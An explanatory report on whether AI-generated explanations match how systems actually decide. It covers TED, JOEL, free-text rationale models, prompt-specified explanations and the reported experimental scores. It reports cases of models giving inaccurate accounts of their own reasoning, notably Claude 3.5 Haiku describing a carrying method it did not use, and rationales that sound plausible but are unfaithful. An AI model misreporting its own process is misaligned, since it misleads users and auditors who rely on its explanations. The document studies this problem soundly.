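# Whether the explanations users ask for match how an AI system decides

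## What it means for an explanation to match a decision

Many organisations use machine-learning systems that output a reason with each decision. A loan officer's system, for example, may deny an application and output "too much existing debt". The officer can repeat that reason to the applicant, who may pay off a credit card before applying again. Both take this to mean that the system denied the application because of the debt.

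The report is true of the system only if the debt played a part in producing the denial. It could be false even if the applicant owes a great deal and an experienced officer would agree that such a debt justifies a denial. The system could have denied the application because the applicant changed jobs last spring, and given the debt as its reason because officers usually gave that reason for applicants of this kind. Paying off the card would then not change the decision.

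*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, uses a convenient notation in which X is what the system receives (here, the loan application), Y is its decision, and E is the explanation it outputs with the decision. The training data for an ordinary classifier contain only X and Y. The paper's framework, Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), adds an E to every example, much as a supervisor shows a new loan officer sample applications and gives the right decision and the reason for each. E can take any form, and it need not refer to anything in X. For example, E can be "Loan information is not trustworthy" even if no field on the application records trustworthiness.

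### Accurate, plausible, faithful

Explanation accuracy is the share of cases in which the system gives the same explanation as a user or expert. If the system and the expert give the same reason for 90 of 100 test cases, explanation accuracy is 90%. Hind and colleagues calculate it the same way as decision accuracy. The calculation uses no information about how the model reached its decision.

Plausibility is how convincing a particular person finds an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson even though a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote. The second method is close to measuring explanation accuracy, which can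 differ from plausibility. For example, two annotators may give different but equally sensible reasons for calling a message hate speech, and a system that reproduces one annotator's reason will not match the other's.

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts this definition from the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task. A model can reach the right answer in an unusual way and still present the textbook argument for it.

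Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation of its arithmetic did not match the computation researchers observed. They traced the computation inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation would be marked correct against a teacher's answer key, and most readers would find it convincing. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. Their method captures only a fraction of a model's total computation, so the two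 paths are a partial picture.

The same split can arise in a joint model, a single model that outputs both the decision and the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large model trained on both tasks could learn both well without using shared information for them. It would then have one procedure for deciding and another for predicting what a person would say about the decision. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, describe an extreme version in which someone asks the audience which features matter when they make the prediction themselves, then presents their answer as the explanation of the model. That explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with how the model works.

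TED comes close to this by design. Hind and colleagues write that their approach is meant to replicate the reasoning of a human user, not to probe the model's reasoning. High explanation accuracy is therefore good evidence that TED does what its designers intended, but it doesn't establish whether "too much existing debt" describes how the system decided.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. A lender's model might deny an application because of a quirk in its training data, and the explanation might cite that quirk. That explanation would be faithful, although no loan officer would have given it and few applicants would accept it.

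### What faithfulness requires

The most common definition of faithfulness, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They object to the habit of confusing faithfulness with plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and assumes it reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

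Two of their rules for evaluation apply directly to systems that give users' own reasons. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The second is that the tests should not use correct answers provided by humans. A method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and those answers bring in people's beliefs about what the model should have done. The second rule is about correct decisions, but the same reasoning applies to correct reasons, so it also rules out explanation accuracy as a measure of faithfulness.

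It is harder to define a model's "reasoning process" and to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests of faithfulness then in use and found three unstated assumptions behind them. The Model Assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers who accept it can quickly reject an explanation method as unfaithful if it explains two models differently even though they make identical decisions. The Prediction Assumption holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. The Linearity Assumption holds that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg presented these as their field's working beliefs and left it to later work to determine whether they are true.

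Several later papers give reasons to doubt the Model Assumption. Lyu and colleagues reject it because different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through quite different steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which makes it hard to establish even that two models "make the same predictions". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory estimates of which parts of the same input mattered. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that more than one algorithm can fit even a single small network. The researchers searched for subsets of neurons whose causal role matched the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found a perfect implementation of each in the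 same network.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation claims. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's internal steps. The carrying account of 36 + 59 describes steps, so it can be confirmed or refuted only by examining the model's internals. "Too much existing debt" can be read as the weaker claim that the decision depended on one item in the application. Two systems that return the same decision for every possible application will also respond identically to a change in the debt, even if their internal steps differ. On this reading, the reason is true of both systems or of neither, so the sorting example is not an objection to it.

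Agreement on past applicants is much weaker. If most people with large debts in a lender's files also had short employment records, a system that uses only debt and one that uses only employment could agree on nearly every file and still disagree about the next applicant.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Because an explanation approximates the process it describes, it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where the two diverge. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or regions of the input but not for others. For example, a lender's stated reasons could be reliable for applicants with very large debts but close to arbitrary for borderline cases, and an average over all applicants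 would hide the difference.

There is no agreed measure of how closely an explanation matches a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical standard, which is that people who read a faithful explanation should predict the model's answers to similar questions better than people who don't. Sun (2026), in a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem". Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy, and different proxies can give conflicting results.

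### Who wants an explanation, and how they ask for it

Hind and colleagues identify four groups who want explanations from an AI system, each for its own purposes.

| Group | What they want to learn | What suits them |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers, such as loan officers, physicians and judges | Whether to trust a recommendation, and what they can learn from it for later decisions | The terms of their own field, with little technical complexity |
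| People affected, such as applicants, patients and employees | Whether the system treated them fairly, and what they could change to get a different result | Simple words, without industry terms or formulas |
| Regulators | Whether decisions are safe and fair, and whether society suffers from them | An account of the overall process, including the training data |
| System builders | Whether the system works as expected, and how to diagnose and improve it | A detailed account of the model's inner workings |

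One explanation cannot serve all four groups, because the detail that one group needs makes the explanation useless to another. "Too much existing debt" may be enough for an applicant. A builder looking for a fault needs to know which inputs the model used and how it combined them, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs a pattern across thousands of denials, which no individual reason can show. Hind and colleagues suggest keeping several versions of the same basic explanation, such as one for a first-time borrower and another for a loan officer or regulator. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) makes the same point and presents AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit of eight explanation algorithms for different audiences.

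Hind and colleagues see their own method as best suited to people who work in the domain, and methods that look inside the model as better suited to builders. This is a sensible guide to style and vocabulary, but people affected by a decision need faithful explanations too. An applicant who spends a year paying down debt because of a stated reason needs that reason to be true at least as much as an engineer does, and the lender may also have a legal duty to state its reasons.

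Users can specify the explanation they want in four ways:

- They can supply examples in the training data. A TED user attaches a reason to each past decision. Other datasets contain free text: for a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, one annotator justified the answer "have fun" by writing that such a meal usually indicates a good time.
- They can fix a vocabulary, such as a list of permitted reasons or a set of named concepts. A fixed list lets an auditor see every reason the system could ever give for denying a loan. It needs some care to write, since "insufficient salary" and "salary too low" would count as different reasons.
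- They can put an instruction in a prompt, asking a language model to explain its answer briefly, say, or in terms a patient would understand. The resulting account is a self-explanation. The request can itself affect the decision, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, because asking for an explanation sometimes lowers the accuracy of the model's answers.
- They can rate finished explanations. Developers then use preference optimization, which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, prefer.

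These methods overlap. TED, for example, uses both training examples and a fixed list. In all four, the user controls the form and content of E but cannot directly see what produced Y. Someone rating two explanations of a loan denial can therefore judge which is clearer, but not which accurately describes the model.

### Feature attribution and counterfactuals

Checking a stated reason therefore requires other evidence about what the decision depended on. Much of it comes from feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A simple method removes one feature, perhaps by substituting a default value, and records how much the output changes. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, explain that when features interact, the order of removal changes the credit each receives. Shapley methods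 address this by averaging a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, usually a sample because there are too many to compute. In one of their credit examples, the Shapley-based tool SHAP attributes an increase of roughly 2.5% in the applicant's estimated probability of default to the loan amount. Sun describes two other approaches. Gradient-based methods calculate attributions from how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input, while a tool called LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. All of these attributions are estimates and can also misrepresent what the decision depended on.

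A counterfactual is a version of the input with something changed, which shows whether the decision changes too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain decisions to the people affected. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it denied the loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. They favour small changes that lead to the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, though they would often give several alternatives, since some changes are easier to make than others. A counterfactual describes how a decision depends on facts about the applicant, but it does not describe the system's internal logic. Fernández-Loría and colleagues keep the explanation short by requiring that the set of changed inputs alters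 the decision and that no smaller part of the set does so alone.

The same reason can be faithful under one of these two ideas and not the other. Suppose a lender denies anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 10%, and one applicant scores 20%. Existing debt contributes 7 points of that score and a short employment record 5, and the contributions add up. Debt has the largest attribution. Without the debt the score would be 13%, and without the short record 15%, so she would still be denied in either case. Removing both would lower the score to 8%, and she would be approved. "Too much existing debt" is faithful if it means that debt contributed the most to her score, but false if she takes it to mean that clearing the debt would have got her the loan.

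## How a system is taught to explain itself in the user's terms

A system that outputs "too much existing debt" must first learn the phrase and the kind of case it goes with. In TED it learns both from the decisions and reasons that experts recorded for past cases. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, write the aim as estimating

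p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | y, x)

The left side is the probability of decision y and reason e together, given the input x. The right side multiplies the probability of the decision by the probability of the reason once the decision is known. If experts would deny 80% of applications like this one, and would cite existing debt in 75% of those denials, the probability of a denial for existing debt is 60%.

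The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any set of decisions and reasons, so it does not require a system to decide before it explains. Putting the reason first, as p(e | x) p(y | e, x), gives the same 60%. The probabilities also describe the experts who labelled the data, not how the model makes its estimate.

### Merging the decision and the reason

The simplest version of TED turns each combination of decision and reason into one class. Hind and colleagues call it the Cartesian-product version and illustrate it with eight patients, three treatments and five reasons for recommending them.

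| Patients | Treatment (Y) | Reason (E) | Merged class (YE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

An encoding step produces the last column by combining the two before it. Any ordinary classification algorithm can then learn to predict the merged class from a patient's data, just as it would have learned to predict the treatment alone. If it predicts A2 for a new patient, a decoding step splits the prediction, and the system outputs treatment A and reason 2.

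Merging can change which treatment the system recommends. Suppose the classifier gives a new patient a 30% probability of A1, 25% of A2, 40% of B3, 3% of B4 and 2% of C5. B3 is the most probable class, so the system recommends treatment B for reason 3. But the probabilities for treatment A add up to 55%, so a classifier that had the same estimates but predicted only treatments would have recommended A. In IBM's tests, adding reasons usually kept the accuracy of decisions the same or improved it slightly. Hind and colleagues suggest algorithms that use the hierarchy in the merged classes, where A1 and A2 are both kinds of A. Such an algorithm could choose the treatment first and then the reason.

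This version suits an organisation that already has a classifier and a short list of reasons. It needs no change to the learning algorithm, and a vendor can keep the algorithm secret. The system cannot pair treatment C with reason 1, because no such class exists, so users will never see a reason that belongs to a different treatment unless the experts paired them that way. The treatment and the reason are then consistent with each other, but the classifier may still have reached B3 through a feature of the patient that reason 3 does not mention.

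The main drawback is that every new reason adds at least one class, and each class needs examples. Patient 8 is the only example of C5.

Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, apply this version to a company that wants to know which employees may leave. One reason for leaving is "Promotion Lag", meaning that the employee believes their last promotion was too long ago. The rules behind this label set the number of months that counts as too long according to the employee's position and organisation within the company. The paper arranges the reasons in three levels of detail, with eight broad reasons at the top and 16 at the next level, where "Promotion Lag" splits into three types by organisation. A manager may find "Promotion Lag" much more useful than a list of dates, but it is harder to check because no single field in the employee's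 record corresponds to it.

### Separate outputs from shared layers

Sometimes there are too many possible explanations to list. In *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, the longer first version of their work, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018) used about 10,000 photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality. They treated the quality rating as the decision (Y) and ratings of 11 visual attributes as the explanation (E). Even if each attribute had only three levels, there would be 177,147 combinations, far more than there were photographs.

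The multi-task version of TED handles such reasons with a neural network that has two sets of outputs. The first layers, which both tasks share, extract visual patterns from the image. The network then divides into two branches, one for the quality rating and the other for the 11 attributes. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors, or losses, of the two branches:

loss = loss_Y + λ loss_E

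A larger λ makes errors in the explanation count for more. Developers choose λ by trial, and the best value for predicting Y may differ from the best value for predicting E. In one set of skin images, Y was a diagnosis and E was one of 47 groups of similar-looking lesions. Predictions of the diagnosis were most accurate at λ = 25, and predictions of the group were most accurate at λ = 1.

This version suits reasons that consist of several ratings or measurements, though developers have to redesign the network to fit them. Its two outputs can also contradict each other. Each group of skin lesions belonged to exactly one diagnosis, but the network's structure still allows it to output "melanoma" together with a group of benign moles. Even when the outputs agree, the two branches may use different information from the shared layers, the concern that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith raised about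 joint models.

### Learning which cases are alike

A third version of TED learns an embedding, which represents each input as a list of numbers, 64 of them in these experiments. Training arranges the lists so that cases with similar decisions and similar reasons end up close together. To measure closeness, Codella and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For two cases a and b with embeddings f(a) and f(b), the loss for decisions is

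L_Y(a, b) = 1 − cos(f(a), f(b)), if |y_a − y_b| ≤ c₁

L_Y(a, b) = max(cos(f(a), f(b)) − m₁, 0), if |y_a − y_b| > c₂

The first line pulls together cases with similar decisions, because the loss is lowest when their cosine similarity is 1. The second pushes apart cases with different decisions, but only until their similarity falls to the margin m₁. Setting c₂ above c₁ leaves some pairs that count as neither similar nor different.

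For the photographs, Codella and colleagues counted two quality ratings as similar if they were within 0.1 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and as different if they were more than 0.3 apart. The margin was 0.25. Two photographs of very different quality with a cosine similarity of 0.60 would thus add 0.35 to the loss, and nothing once their similarity had dropped to 0.25. A second loss, L_E, does the same for reasons, with its own thresholds and margin. The total is

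L = L_Y + w L_E

where w sets the weight of the reasons.

To handle a new case, the system finds its nearest neighbours in the training set (between one and 20 in the experiments). It then averages their decisions and their reasons, giving closer neighbours more weight.

The embedding version is useful when people cannot interpret the input. One of the datasets describes each of 476 molecules by nearly 5,000 chemical features, such as the angles between bonds, and includes people's ratings of how "sour", "musky" or "burnt" each one smells. An explanation based on bond angles would mean little to most people. This version also suits users who can tell which cases are alike but would struggle to say why. Codella and colleagues point out that people searching a collection of past cases already indicate which results they find similar, and that these choices could be used to train the embedding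 without extra effort.

Here the decision and the reason come from the same neighbours, so displaying those neighbours would accurately show the last step of the system's calculation. The averaged reason is less informative about that step. If someone deleted every stored reason after training, the system would still find the same neighbours and make the same decision.

### Filling in missing reasons

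All three versions need reasons for the training cases. Codella and colleagues cite studies in which experts labeling new data often took no longer to give a label and a reason than to give the label alone. Reasons are harder to get for old data, because the person who made the decision may have left or forgotten why. In other cases the label records an outcome nobody decided, such as whether a borrower defaulted, and an expert can only guess at the cause from the loan application.

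Hind, Wei and Zhang propose a way to use data in which only some cases have reasons:

1. Take the cases that have a reason, and train a model to predict E from X and Y.
2. Use this model to fill in a reason for every other case.
3. Train TED on the full set as usual.

The first model has an easier task than TED because it already knows the decision. The researchers trained one such model for each of the two possible decisions, so each could choose only among reasons that fit its decision. They randomly deleted reasons from two datasets, one on home-equity credit and one on employee retention. With only 10% of the reasons left, accuracy fell slightly for most of the algorithms they tried.

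This may be harder in practice, because the researchers generated their decisions and reasons from logical rules, which they suggest may take few examples to learn. Experts who explain only some of their cases are also unlikely to choose them at random. If loan officers mostly explained the obvious denials, the first model would have few examples for predicting the reasons behind borderline ones. In any case, most of the reasons that TED then learns from are a model's predictions of what an expert would have written about a decision already known.

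### Concepts and feedback from experts

One reason is often not enough to explain a decision. A fraud analyst, for example, may reject a payment because both the customer and the delivery address look suspicious. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called JOEL that can give several reasons at once. JOEL's developers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, worked with analysts to compile a list of concepts such as "Suspicious Items" and "Good customer history".

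JOEL is a neural network whose parts run in sequence. Its hidden layers process the transaction, a concept layer gives a score to each concept, and a decision layer uses the output of the concept layer to decide whether the transaction is fraudulent. Training reduces the errors in the concepts and in the decision together. In a follow-up, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, write the combined loss as

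L = α L_D + (1 − α) L_E

where L_D is the loss for the decision, L_E is the loss for the concepts, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

Unlike multi-task TED, JOEL feeds the output of its concept layer into its decision layer, so a change in the concept scores can change the decision. Belém and colleagues warn that learning to decide and to explain in parallel may produce decisions "decoupled from the explanations". JOEL's design, which resembles a concept bottleneck model, does not guarantee faithfulness either. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that a network can output concepts without using their meaning when it decides.

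JOEL's first explanations came from an older fraud system of hand-written rules. One rule fired when a user had tried several different cards in the past week. The researchers linked it to "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment", and gave both labels to every transaction that triggered it. Specialists supervised about 300 such links, which were enough to label 9.3 million transactions. This method produces training data with little manual work, but the labels record which of the old system's rules applied, not reasons given by an analyst. The labels were also uneven, because the rules existed to catch fraud and few of them corresponded to concepts that describe honest customers.

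Analysts then correct the system as they work. An analyst sees a transaction with JOEL's fraud score and concepts, makes her own decision, and marks the patterns she based it on. After a set number of reviews, JOEL updates its parameters to match the analysts' answers more closely. Only analysts who meet a minimum level of accuracy can teach it.

The researchers tested this with 1,561 transactions that three analysts had already labelled, using the first 800 for training, 200 for tuning and 561 for the final test. Teaching raised the average concept score but lowered the scores for four of the 12 concepts. The researchers suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently. The feedback shows which patterns the analyst used, so the training rewards agreement with her.

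Belém and colleagues tried two ways to better combine the plentiful rule-based labels with the few from experts. In the first, they trained the network on the rule-based labels, then fine-tuned only its concept and decision layers on the experts' labels to preserve the network's ability to detect fraud. In the second, they mixed both kinds of label in every training batch.

### Explanations in free text

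Language models removed the need for a fixed list. The dataset *e-SNLI*, from Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), made much of this work possible. It adds explanations to a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, a task in which a system judges whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that a person holding a stick is using their hands, so those hands are not empty.

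Crowdworkers, 6,325 in all, wrote an average of 860 explanations each. They first highlighted the words that mattered most for the label, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of those words and some others. Software rejected anything shorter than three words or copied from the original sentences. The researchers also searched for formulaic explanations that only restated the two sentences, found them in 11% of cases, and collected new ones. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, they judged about 10% to be wrong overall, and almost 20% for pairs where the first sentence implied the second.

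The crowdworkers who wrote the explanations in *e-SNLI* saw the correct label first, so a model trained on them learns from people justifying a judgement that someone else had already made. TED's designers prefer to have the same expert supply the decision and the reason together, which at least gives the expert a chance to report their own thinking.

Camburu and colleagues trained a model that did much the same. It converted the two sentences into a list of numbers, and a classifier used this list to choose the label. A second component received the same list and the label, and wrote an explanation one word at a time. In this model the factors p(y | x) and p(e | y, x) do correspond to two steps of computation, with the label first. During training the second component received the correct label, but in use it received the classifier's choice, so the model could produce a sensible-looking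 argument for a wrong label. The training loss again combined the two tasks with a weight α, which the researchers set to 0.6 because that value gave the most accurate labels. They also built a pipeline that wrote the explanation first.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write the label and the explanation as a single text, without separate components. They started from T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. For a film review, the input begins with "explain sentiment:" and the model writes "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". If the input omits "explain", the model writes only "negative". This lets developers mix training examples with and without explanations. On *e-SNLI*, 100 explanations were enough for the model to match human explanations more closely than Camburu and colleagues' model had.

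The ability to explain also carried over to new data. Narang and colleagues trained the model on *e-SNLI* explanations and a second inference dataset that had labels but no explanations. People judged 82% of its explanations for the second dataset correct. These ratings were the only available measure because there were no human explanations to compare them with.

The model's explanations scored closer to those in the datasets than the researchers' own explanations did. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned superficial stylistic habits from the datasets' annotators. They also caution that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

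Later work needed far fewer examples. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) trained models on only 48 examples per task to produce outputs in the form "[label] because [explanation]". The wording of the input strongly affected the results. On *e-SNLI*, adding the tags "premise" and "hypothesis" to a question about a pair of sentences raised label accuracy from about 41% to 75%. Raters found the explanations from larger models more plausible. They gave those of GPT-3, the largest model in the study, an average plausibility score of about 51 out of 100, compared with 76 for explanations written by people.

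*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) combines this approach with an idea similar to filling in missing reasons. One "teacher" model learns to predict labels and another learns to write explanations. Both train on a few labelled examples and on their own outputs for further data. A single model then learns both tasks from the teachers, with an extra training loss meant to tie its explanations to its labels.

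### Asking for a form in the prompt

With current language models, users can describe the explanation they want. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, classify content according to a policy that a developer writes in the prompt. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which need many training examples and must be retrained whenever the policy changes.

The policy can also specify the permitted reasons. In an example from the documentation of Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, the policy forbids requests for passwords or secret keys and allows only two replies, one reporting no violation and the other a violation in the category "secrets". That category serves the same purpose as a reason in TED, although nobody supplied examples of it.

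Models of this kind also write out their reasoning before they give the decision. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a response with two parts, the reasoning and the decision, with the decision in the developer's chosen format. It recommends using the reasoning to audit why the model made a classification, which assumes that the reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's published scores measure how accurately the models classify, not whether their reasoning is faithful. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger model scored 46.3% on a test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking.

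Moving the request from the training data to the prompt changes what the reasons mean. In TED, "insufficient job stability" gets its meaning from all the cases in which a lender's officers used it. In a prompt, it means whatever the model's general training suggests, plus anything the prompt adds. Two lenders who use the phrase differently would get the same interpretation unless each spelled out its own. The explanation's style also reflects the developer's earlier training, including preference optimization, in which the lender has no say.

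A list of reasons in a prompt is also less binding than TED's merged classes, which make it impossible to output a reason the experts never used. A language model writes text and may depart from the list, so the lender's own software has to check each reply.

The form of the explanation can now affect the decision. Hind and colleagues suggested that TED could reword a reason for different readers after the model had made its prediction, without changing the decision. A request in a prompt, however, is part of the model's input. With s as the requested style, the model produces a decision y and an explanation e from p(y, e | x, s), so changing s from "for a loan officer" to "for a first-time borrower" could also change y. A lender could test for this by submitting the same applications with both instructions and comparing the decisions.

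Finally, a lender that only writes a prompt has no expert reasons to compare the system's explanations with, unless its officers write some for a sample of cases. A TED dataset contains an expert's reason for every test case, which makes it possible to calculate explanation accuracy. Without such reasons, the lender must ask people whether the explanations seem right, as Narang and colleagues did for the dataset that had no written reasons.

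## Scoring explanations against those the users gave

IBM researchers measured TED's explanation accuracy in tests between 2018 and 2020. It was above 95% in the best-known tests, but those used a set of rules in place of the expert.

### Tic-tac-toe and loan repayment

Hind and colleagues began with tic-tac-toe, where a few rules can give a move and a reason for every position. If the player could complete a row, that was the right move, and the reason was "Win". If not, the right move was to stop the opponent from completing a row ("Block") or, failing that, to put two in a row with the third square empty ("Threat"). If none of these was possible, the right move was to take an empty square, preferably the centre ("Empty").

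The researchers labelled all 4,520 legal positions in which the game was not yet over, trained a small neural network to choose moves on 90% of them, and tested it on the rest. It chose the right move in 96.5% of the test positions. They then trained a second network on 36 classes, each combining one of nine squares with one of four reasons. It chose the right move in 97.4% of the test positions and the right explanation in 96.3%. The second network chose the right move in about four more of the 452 test positions, which is weak evidence that the reasons helped, but suggests that having four times as many classes did no harm.

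The second experiment used data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. The data showed whether each borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, but contained no reasons. To create some, the researchers used an algorithm that found two rules for identifying good borrowers:

- A borrower with at least 23 satisfactory credit accounts needs an external risk score of at least 70, and revolving debt (such as credit card balances) of at most 63% of the credit limit.
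- A borrower with fewer accounts needs a score of at least 76, and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit.

A borrower got a bad rating for failing the score condition, the debt condition or both. With two rules, there were six possible reasons for a bad rating and two for a good one. For example, a borrower with 30 accounts, a score of 74 and debt at 70% of the limit would get a bad rating because of the debt.

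These rules predicted actual repayment with 72% accuracy. TED requires the decisions and reasons in its training data to be consistent, so Hind and colleagues changed the recorded outcome wherever it contradicted the rules, which implies changing it for roughly 28% of borrowers. Someone who had paid on time could appear in the training data as delinquent, with too much debt as the reason.

The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Trained without reasons, it matched the relabelled outcomes 99.2% of the time. Trained with them, it predicted the correct reason 99.4% of the time and the correct outcome 99.6% of the time. Each reason belonged to only one outcome, so the researchers used the predicted reason to look up the outcome.

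The 99.6% measures agreement with the two rules. The rules correctly predict what borrowers did about 72% of the time, so a model that agrees with them this closely would do about as well. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that how they generated the data may have made the scores "artificially high". They conclude that a model can learn users' explanations very accurately to the extent that those explanations follow simple logic.

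### Photographs, smells and skin lesions

In their 2018 tests on photographs, Codella and colleagues used judgements that people had made for other purposes. They divided the ratings of aesthetic quality into three bands. A network trained on quality alone put 41.4% of the 1,000 test photographs in the right band, compared with 52.6% for an embedding trained on both quality and the 11 visual attributes. The best predictions of the attributes were off by an average of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

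For the molecules, the decision was how pleasant people found the smell, and the explanation was their ratings of 19 qualities such as "musky". The best embedding put 45 of the 69 test molecules in the right third for pleasantness, compared with 36 for the best ordinary model. But the embedding did worse on the original 100-point scale, where it was off by more than 10 points on average and the ordinary models by about 9. A model trained only on the ratings of the 19 qualities and an embedding trained only on pleasantness predicted those ratings about equally well.

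For the skin images in Codella and colleagues' 2019 paper, the decision was a diagnosis and the explanation was a group of similar-looking lesions. The results show that one can be much more accurate than the other.

| Method | Correct diagnosis | Correct group |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on diagnoses only | 70.5% | – |
| Network trained on groups only | 66.3% | 41.1% |
| Two-branch network, λ = 1 | 65.4% | 44.7% |
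| Two-branch network, λ = 25 | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Embedding trained on diagnoses | 71.8% | 16.2% |
| Embedding trained on groups | 73.3% | 33.7% |

The method that diagnosed most accurately gave the wrong group as its explanation for two-thirds of the images. In at least 39% of cases, it must have combined a correct diagnosis with an incorrect explanation. The method with the best explanations was less accurate at diagnosis than a network trained without explanations. All the diagnostic scores were modest, given that a system that always answered "benign mole" would have scored about 67% on a test set with the same proportion of benign moles as the full dataset.

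Nobody in these datasets had given the "explanation" as a reason for the "decision". People rated a smell as both musky and unpleasant, but they did not say they disliked it because it was musky. A non-expert had sorted the skin lesions by appearance. The scores measure how well a model predicts two related human judgements about the same thing.

### More reasons, inconsistent reasons and missing reasons

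In their 2020 study, Hind and colleagues went back to using rules to control the number and consistency of the reasons. They used the FICO data again, with new rules and nine reasons, along with the data on employees who might leave a company. They tested four algorithms: random forest, logistic regression, support vector machines (SVM) and LightGBM, a widely used method that builds decision trees one after another.

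To get more than 30 reasons from the FICO data, the researchers listed more of the conditions that an applicant had failed. An applicant denied for high debt might also learn that her credit history was too short. The random forest's accuracy stayed close to 100% for both decisions and explanations. Logistic regression was also stable, and adding reasons improved its decisions by up to 3.2%.

LightGBM and SVM became unstable when there were many reasons, and in some settings their average explanation accuracy fell to 50%. LightGBM's decisions also became less accurate, and a version that predicted only the decision sometimes outperformed the TED version by 40%. A company that already used LightGBM could therefore lose much of the model's decision accuracy by adding a long list of reasons.

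The next test simulated inconsistent experts. One loan officer might regard debt above 60% of the credit limit as high, while another might use 65%. The researchers modelled this by making the category random near each threshold:

P(category at or below ℓ | x) = g((t_ℓ − x) / (τσ))

Here x is the applicant's debt, t_ℓ is the upper threshold of category ℓ, σ is the standard deviation of debt among applicants, and τ sets the amount of disagreement. The logistic function g turns any number into a probability. If the threshold between medium and high debt is 60% of the limit, σ is 30 percentage points and τ is 0.3, then an applicant whose debt is 69% of her limit gets g(−1), or about 0.27, so the simulated officer calls her debt high 73% of the time. The officers nearly always agree about applicants further from the threshold. A second kind of noise moved some applicants into a neighbouring category,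 as if an officer had misread the file.

No model can fully predict random variation, so the researchers compared the algorithms with an "oracle" that was given the original rules. Random forest and LightGBM performed almost as well as the oracle. LightGBM was stable in this test, which had only nine reasons. Logistic regression did worse but declined gradually, and SVM remained erratic.

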